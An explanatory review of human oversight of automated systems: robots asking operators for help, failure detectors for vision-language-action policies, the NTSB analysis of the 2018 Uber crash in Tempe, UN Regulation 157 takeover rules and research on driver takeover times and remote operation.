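*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2025) measured how much operators differ. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. The robot's movements were pre-recorded, so everyone saw it get stuck or take a wrong turn at the same places. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to go to.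 The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much the robot would have explored.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, often on obvious signs such as the robot standing still. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover. They also pointed it away from the obstacle, whereas novices in one tunnel sent it into the narrow passage where it was going to get stuck. After novices intervened, the robot did not explore significantly more than it did without help. The other two groups improved on the robot's own performance overall. In one of the four tunnels, though, the robot did better alone than with human help, because its mistake came late and few participants noticed it.

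Operators' confidence in their interventions was a poor guide to their skill. Novices rated it at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8, and the middle group at 4.2. Self-rated confidence therefore can't replace measuring *h*.

Most participants preferred a robot that asks for help, and 25 of the 27 said they would help if it did. The preference was strongest among novices, whose answers may help the robot least, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With only five experienced operators, the study gives only a rough picture of expert behaviour. Its statistical tests also treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences look more certain than they are.

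### Learning when to ask

The same laboratory, at Australia's science agency CSIRO, then used data from this simulator to train a trigger. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses offline reinforcement learning, which works out from logs of past missions which choices lead to the most reward. The robot's only choice is whether to carry on or ask. A neural network estimates the future reward of each option from the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much after a person intervenes.

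The reward determines how readily the robot asks. It gains 1 point for each step that adds to the explored area and loses 1 for each step that does not. When it asks and a person's intervention adds an area Δ, the reward is

1 + 10 / (1 + e^−Δ),

which is between 6 and 11 points. An intervention that brings no progress costs 1 point, and so does an alert that nobody answers if the robot then gets going by itself. Even an alert with a one in five chance of useful help therefore has a positive expected reward, of at least 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The designers still decide what a question costs, but they do it through these numbers instead of a threshold.

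Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three others. Under the threshold policy, the robot asks for help when it has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The score-based policy applies cutoffs directly to the two predictions, so the robot asks when its expected progress without help is below 0.2 and expected helpfulness is above 0.2. LinUCB, a standard learning method, estimates the immediate reward of each option and adds a bonus for options it has little data on. In simulation, operators modelled on real novices and experts answered every alert immediately.

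| Trigger | Area explored, expert / novice (m²) | Recovery time, expert / novice (s) | Area per alert, expert / novice (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 / 190 | 71 / 101 | 8.3 / 4.7 |
| Score-based | 219 / 205 | 44 / 64 | 14.6 / 10.8 |
| LinUCB | 224 / 206 | 39 / 57 | 16.8 / 13.2 |
| Learned policy | 232 / 217 | 29 / 41 | 21.1 / 16.7 |

The learned policy did best on every measure. But the score-based rule achieved more than half of the learned policy's gain in explored area over the threshold policy, so more of the benefit comes from predicting whether help will work than from planning ahead. The researchers also replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with the intervention.

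Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its labels for detected objects. On average, the robot explored 569 m² without alerts, 596 m² with threshold alerts and 678 m² with the learned policy. The learned policy sent fewer alerts than the threshold policy (10.7 per session compared with 17.0), and more of them led to an intervention and further progress (63% compared with 47%). Workload was also lowest with the learned policy, but participants did not trust the robot more or rate the alerts as more useful. They did not try the score-based or LinUCB policies, so the study does not show whether people would notice the difference between the learned policy and a simpler rule that also uses the two predictions.

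This trigger responds to lost progress and, unlike SPIRIT's, does not directly account for perception confidence. A robot that mistakes a drop for level ground and walks briskly towards it is making good progress, so the policy is unlikely to ask for help.

### Warnings before a robot policy fails

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models have no separate perception confidence to monitor, because a single network turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. These models depend heavily on a clear view. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that obstructing the view cut the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA, from 57% to 17%. Researchers therefore look for signs of failure in the network's internal activity.

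Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network called VLA-TuG to read this activity and give a failure score at every step. Like *SAFE* (2025), an earlier detector, they date a failure from the first visible mistake or, if there is none, from when a human would take over. VLA-TuG learns only from the part of a failed attempt before that moment, so that it picks up signs of a coming failure. Like RCIP's, its calibration accepts a threshold only if a statistical test shows that both false alarms and missed failures are within set limits. The next table gives averages for the simulated runs that passed.

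| Limit on false alarms | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: failures caught in time | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.3% | 39.2% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| 30% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 31.1% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

An alarm counts as "in time" if it comes at or before the start of the failure, so it may give only a fraction of a second's warning. With a limit of 10%, none of the 14 runs passed. The robot in these tests failed more than half of its attempts, which makes the alarms look more useful than they would be on a better robot. On familiar tasks, if a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the settings in the 20% row would give about 29 timely alarms and about 99 false ones.

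On a stove task with a real robot, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) detected 8 of 11 failures and gave one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. Operators usually stopped it about two seconds after the failure had begun, so a typical alarm came at about the moment of failure and gave little advance warning.

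Other detectors save time without giving much warning. *OGAM* (2026) monitors whether the policy attends to the right object. It detected 87–100% of failures, typically 5 to 12 seconds into the attempt, with 3–5% false stops. In most of the failures it missed, the robot attended to the right object but then mishandled it, which no check on perception would reveal.

How early an alarm must come depends on what can still be done to prevent the failure. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured this deadline for an arm that carries objects at high speed on a flat plate. They replayed the same movement with an emergency stop at different times to find the last moment when stopping still kept the object from falling. An alarm after that point is too late, even if the object has not yet fallen.

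For vision-language-action models, the last point at which a failing robot can still recover often comes early. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reran 66 simulated failures from saved moments, many times from each. Only 14 had any saved moment from which the robot, on its own, still had about an even chance of success. Allowing a short scripted recovery, in which the arm froze and drew back before trying again, raised the number to 34. With the script, the last such moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220, while a monitor for lack of progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

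Late alarms can still save time if the robot stops and starts again, but false alarms then waste a lot of it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that one reset is equivalent to ten successful attempts. Stopping a failed attempt early saved 0.09 resets on average, while a false alarm added 1.24, including the extra attempt. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures. For every 100 successes, the robot had about 16 failures and the monitor caught 14 of them, which was enough to offset one false alarm, but the monitor gave about seven.

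Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly better than leaving the robot alone on the two main test sets, where the robots failed in 11% and 14% of attempts. One monitor reduced costs on a weakened robot that failed 34% of the time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not test calls to a person. A person might rescue attempts that the script could not, but would need time to answer while the robot's chances of success were falling.

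## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs those seconds from the car's data.

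The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). It drove a fixed test route at up to 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, had to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The ADS alerted the operator when it was about to leave its mapped route or when a component failed. The NTSB describes no alert for an object that the software could not identify, so the operator had to notice such objects herself.

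### Labels and predicted paths

The automated driving system (ADS) gave every object it detected one of four labels: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". The label determined how the system predicted the object's path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The system did not assume that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from a person's movement if it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough.

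The software also predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, but it discarded that history whenever the object's label changed. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk, and the ADS never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg; Vasquez has just looked down |
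| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Lidar (laser sensor) detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | History discarded |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | History discarded at each switch |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | History discarded |
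| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | ADS plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; ADS plans to slow gently |
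| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the software's predicted paths put Herzberg in front of the car. After each change of label, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted for two readings in a row, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. The plan to steer around her would have taken the car to her right, the direction she was walking, and it failed within 0.3 seconds. The car slowed slightly before the alarm only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

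### Evidence in the changing labels

The NTSB published the labels but not the confidence scores, so we don't know whether any score was low. The software may have assigned a high score to "vehicle" at one moment and to "bicycle" the next. If so, a trigger that compares each score with a threshold would never have fired, even though the labels contradicted each other.

A trigger could instead count label changes. The label had changed at least four times by 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision. The car needed about 42 metres to stop under Uber's braking limits, so a rule that braked after four changes could have prevented the crash. Such a rule might also have stopped the car for many harmless objects, but the NTSB gives no figures on how often labels changed in ordinary driving.

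Keeping the tracking history would probably have helped more, because successive positions show that an object is crossing the road whether it is a bicycle, a person or something unknown. The software could have predicted that Herzberg was heading into the car's lane without first classifying her.

The software's treatment of "other" objects made matters worse. It could predict movement for a vehicle or a bicycle, but it treated an unknown object as stationary, so the car took less precaution around objects it failed to identify.

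Uber's software did not anticipate people crossing outside crosswalks, although the company had reason to expect it. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company used motorized dummies to train operators to look out for them.

### The one-second delay

The ADS treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, a practice Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

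Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because of false alarms, in which the system detected a hazard that did not exist and might make an extreme manoeuvre in response. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, though the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of those collisions.

If the hazard remained after one second, the ADS braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

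These rules worked badly together. The delay applied only when the car needed to brake harder than its limits allowed. Unless the hazard moved away or the operator intervened, waiting a second meant the car needed to brake even harder, so the ADS was very likely to sound the alarm and slow the car only gently.

In Tempe, the delay used up most of the time left before the collision. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began and less than 4 metres away when it ended. Police measurements showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have just avoided the collision, and would at least have greatly reduced the car's speed at impact.

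Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, however, because the ADS could increase its braking by only 5 m/s³. The car would have slowed by about 8 mph in the time available and hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. To slow the car much more, Uber would also have had to let the ADS brake more abruptly.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. In the simulations, its system avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, also found that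 a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### What the operator could have done

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five.

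The backup driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the ADS, but the tablet's records show no activity at the time. According to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, she told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Herzberg becomes visible in the dashboard camera footage only about two seconds before impact, but the camera made the road look darker than it was. When police recreated the scene four nights later, an officer in the car could see a person at the edge of the road from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

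The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure allows for a bend in the road, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time.

Vasquez had already looked up when the alarm sounded. According to the preliminary report, quoted in Fortune (2018), the system "is not designed to alert the operator". The final report did find an alert, but it came too late to help. The delay was partly meant to give the operator time to take over, yet the ADS gave no signal when the delay began. In Volvo's simulation, the car's original warning system would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That might have been enough for an attentive driver, but people who have been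 watching automation often take longer to respond.

### Who was responsible

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

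It criticised Uber's self-driving unit for having no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The unit had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars, while GM's Cruise continued to use two, according to Fortune (2019). The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on the tablet.

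Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez's lawyers argued that the company should share the legal consequences, as IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash* notes.

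Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the crash to illustrate a wider pattern in which a human operator is blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Elish describes how news coverage turned to Vasquez soon after the video came out, and quotes Tempe's police chief saying that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

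Marc Green, who writes about human error on the site Visual Expert, objects more directly to the NTSB's conclusion. Green argues that the ADS should have requested a takeover early enough to avoid the collision, and that the NTSB left the ADS out of its contributing factors. Green also says the finding against Vasquez contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasizes how poorly people monitor automation.

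The probable-cause statement does omit the software, but the NTSB's detailed findings criticize the software's inability to predict Herzberg's path, its rules for emergency braking and the loss of Volvo's safety systems. Elish's concept fits Vasquez only in part. She had more control than the pilots and nuclear plant operators in Elish's other examples, because she had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and she also broke a rule she knew about. But Uber had caught 18 operators using phones, so it should have expected that an operator would sometimes be looking away when the ADS failed. Nobody braked that night because of Vasquez's conduct, and Uber's decisions had made one person's inattention enough to cause a death.

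### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its new software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the ADS brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision, and raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking can increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It worked with Volvo to keep the car's own collision warning and emergency braking switched on. It also put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

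Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers had studied closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other hazards. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. But Uber was then testing at low speed on one short loop, so this does not show that the car could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

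## How fast drivers and remote operators take over

Uber's operator in Tempe was supposed to watch the road for the whole trip. But in a conditionally automated car, which SAE International calls Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car sends a takeover request, and then must drive again. The request has to come early enough for the driver to stop what they are doing, work out what is happening and drive safely.

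### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for these cars. It covers systems that drive a car on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand".

For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. It must ask as soon as it detects an unexpected event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, or a failure that leaves the system unable to meet the regulation.

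The driver's state can also trigger a takeover request. The car must send one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, then sends a takeover request after at most 15 seconds of warning.

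The regulation sets no level of perception confidence at which the car must request a handover. It requires the car to recognise every situation that calls for one, and the manufacturer declares which types of situation these are. If the car fails to detect the roadworks, it sends no request, and the detailed timetable for what happens after a request never starts.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
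|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger and adds one that the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop, with hazard lights on and braking that should normally stay within 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Switches the system off until the driver restarts the car |

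The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. If the car can change lanes by itself, it should look for the safest place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its lane. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop without the ten-second wait.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore ask the driver to take over more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. If the car first detects roadworks from 200 metres away, it will reach them in 5.5 seconds at that speed, so it has to slow down without waiting for the driver. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane, and to make an emergency manoeuvre by itself when avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more.

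### The rule and the cars in 2026

The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It initially limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself when it has to stop.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Regulation No. 157 continues alongside them, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the regulations that the UN has amended or is amending to fit the new rules.

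Mercedes won German approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021, but left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and later out of the revised EQS. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026), the system worked only in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on mapped roads, and cost German buyers €5,000 to €9,000. Mercedes' technology chief said the company would skip Level 3 and aim for cars that need no driver as a backup, which he expects after 2030.

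Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, but is still developing the technology. Stellantis shelved its own system before selling it, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

All three are putting more effort into Level 2 systems, which steer and brake on many more roads but require the driver to supervise throughout. This removes the formal handover to a driver who has been looking away, but the driver has to notice the car's mistakes, often without a request to take over.

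### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

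Much of the variation comes from how much time the experimenters allowed. In one experiment, participants who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants saw a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds to take over. Drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position.

The next table shows the average change in takeover time when experimenters varied one thing and kept the rest the same.

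| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

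The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though older people usually react more slowly in simple tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

These averages are probably too low for ordinary use. Most of the experiments tested each participant more than once, and practice makes people faster, whereas a car owner might go for weeks without a takeover request. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. And only five experiments used a real car, while nearly all used simulators, where a slow response has no real consequences.

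Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers without a hazard, like those before a planned motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car asked them to resume control. They took much longer than drivers in the earlier, more urgent experiments. Reading made their takeover times longer and more variable. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers who were monitoring and from 3.2 to 21.0 seconds for those who were reading.

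Nothing forced these drivers to hurry, so they might have been able to respond faster than their long times suggest. But a planned exit isn't urgent either, so an owner may well respond just as slowly. Under Regulation No. 157, the car could then begin to stop before the owner takes over.

### Why the average is a bad deadline

The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports on the university's experiment and advises designers to plan for the whole range of takeover times. A deadline set at the average could be too short for many drivers. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 41% of drivers would miss a 3-second deadline.

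The table compares these drivers with a slower group, who average 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 3.

| Deadline | Late responses per 1,000 (average 3 s) | Late responses per 1,000 (average 6 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 407 | 891 |
| 6 s | 44 | 407 |
| 8 s | 10 | 199 |
| 10 s | 3 | 94 |

A ten-second deadline works well for the first group, but almost one in ten of the second group will miss it. The two groups might be the same people, first facing an obstacle and later approaching their exit. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grows with the average (correlation 0.82), so conditions that slow people down also tend to produce more very slow responses.

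The slowest real takeovers are probably slower than those in this example, because a smooth curve fitted to alert drivers doesn't account for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from rare responses beyond even the 99.999th percentile, and that their data can't establish a safe time budget.

The consequences of a missed deadline depend on the car's fallback. If the automation switched off after 3 seconds, about 400 of every 1,000 cars in the first group would have nobody driving them. A car that meets Regulation No. 157 keeps driving for at least ten seconds and then stops, so a driver who responds too late usually causes an unnecessary stop. That can still be dangerous on a motorway, especially if the car stops in its lane.

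### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding why the car requested a takeover. Most takeover experiments measure the time until the driver first moves the controls, commonly defined as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. Researchers can infer little from such a small movement about whether the driver has checked the next lane.

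Several experiments found that people took over quickly but dangerously, braking hard or steering sharply, when they had little time or a demanding task. According to Liang (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that longer time budgets generally make takeovers slower but better. A short takeover time may therefore be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that judged 10 seconds adequate.

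Steering takes longer still to return to normal. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, measured how steadily drivers kept their lane after resuming control in a simulator. Drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position. They were controlling the car during that time, but not as well as they would later.

*How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured drivers' understanding of traffic separately from their physical response. Its 34 participants watched animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own car. Their placement of the cars improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed were still improving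 at 20 seconds.

A driver who takes over after 3 seconds may know that a car is in the next lane but not how quickly it is approaching. This matters more for a lane change than for braking in a straight line, so a car should ask for help with a lane change earlier.

Regulation No. 157 partly accounts for the difference. When a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. This is better than sensing hands alone, but a driver can pass the check after looking at the road for a second, long before the 7 to 12 seconds that Lu and colleagues' participants needed.

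### Remote operators who join cold

Lu and colleagues studied drivers, but the task in their study resembles a remote operator's even more closely. Participants saw an unfamiliar scene on a screen and had to work out what was around the car. A real operator may also have several camera views and a map, which add information but take time to look through. Unlike a driver, the operator can't feel the car move and has no memory of the road leading up to the scene.

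An operator can spend 20 seconds studying the scene if the car has already stopped, but not if it is still moving.

A quick answer isn't always a good one. People in the CSIRO tunnel experiment had to choose between answering quickly and waiting to see more, and the novices stepped in soonest but gave the robot no significant help. Robotaxi operators could face the same choice.

The time per call also limits how many vehicles one person can serve. Robotics researchers call this number the "fan-out" and estimate it as

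fan-out = (time a vehicle works alone + time per call) / time per call.

If a call takes 30 seconds, one person can serve 43 vehicles only if each runs without help for an average of 21 minutes between calls. If the operator needs another 10 seconds to understand each scene, the average must rise to 28 minutes.

This formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that calls arrive one after another with no overlap. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time vehicles spend waiting, either in a queue or because the operator hasn't noticed they need help. Queues form well before the operator is fully occupied. In the standard model of a single operator with random calls, callers wait an average of one call length, or 30 seconds here, when the operator is busy half the time. When the operator is busy 90% of the time, the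 average wait is nine call lengths, or four and a half minutes. A shared pool of operators shortens the wait at the same workload, provided that the vehicles don't all call at once.

### Driving through a delay

A remote driver also steers by video that is slightly out of date. Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?*, tested 28 people in a driving simulator with different delays. Driving was already worse at a delay of about 300 milliseconds, and participants lost confidence in remote driving during the study. A variable delay did not consistently make their driving worse. Some of the network delays reported by robotaxi companies are around 300 milliseconds or higher.

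Delay makes a driver overcorrect. Suppose a car has drifted to the left and the remote driver steers right. The picture still shows the car too far left for a moment after it has begun to move back, so the driver keeps steering right and the car goes past the centre of the lane. A simple model of this is

rate of correction = *k* × (distance from the centre, as it was *τ* seconds ago),

where *k* is how strongly the driver corrects and *τ* is the delay. The car overshoots when *k* × *τ* is above about 0.37, and its swings grow larger and larger when it is above about 1.57. With *k* = 2 per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds gives 0.2 and no overshoot. A delay of 0.3 seconds gives 0.6, so the car overshoots a few times and then settles.

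This model leaves out people's ability to anticipate the car's movement, so skilled drivers should do better than it predicts. They can also correct more gently, but the car then travels further before it is back in the centre, so gentle correction is safe only at low speed. At 10 mph, the limit for Tesla's remote driving, the car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. A low speed limit like this does more for safety than a small improvement in the network.

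### Attention over long periods

Level 3 drivers and remote assistants can do something else until they get a request. Test operators, Level 2 drivers and remote supervisors with a stop button have to keep watching, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

Mackworth (1948) demonstrated this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, which grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once a second, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate then changed little. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

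Most of the decline came within the first hour, so shortening an eight-hour shift to six would not prevent it. Frequent breaks or a change of task should help more. Driving offers more to look at than Mackworth's dial, which may slow the decline, but the events that matter are much rarer. His double jumps came about every two and a half minutes, while a supervisor of a good automated car might see nothing go wrong for weeks.

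Level 3 drivers have to take over in a scene they have not been watching. Moving to Level 2 addresses this by requiring them to watch throughout, but they have less reason to pay attention as the system improves.

### Alerts and driver monitoring

Supporters of shared control argue that good alerts and driver-facing cameras can solve much of this. The evidence for alerts is fairly strong. Zhang and colleagues estimated that in a typical urgent situation, a driver looking away from the road takes over in 2.66 seconds without a sound, 2.15 seconds with one, and 1.80 seconds with a sound and a vibration. Regulation No. 157 already requires a sound or vibration from the start, so systems that comply with it already have most of this benefit.

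Further improvements to the alert will probably add little. Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers to take over and building longer-range sensors to give them more time. They also advise against letting drivers hold a device if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead. The regulation requires the car to switch off entertainment on its own screens when it requests a takeover, but the car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, so traffic law has to ban holding one.

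Driver monitoring can catch someone who has left the seat or fallen asleep, and it can keep a supervising driver's eyes on the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether that is enough. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large bag.

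Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it, even though some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to deal with it. A monitoring camera would have classed these drivers as attentive, because it measures where people look and can't detect whether they realise they need to act.

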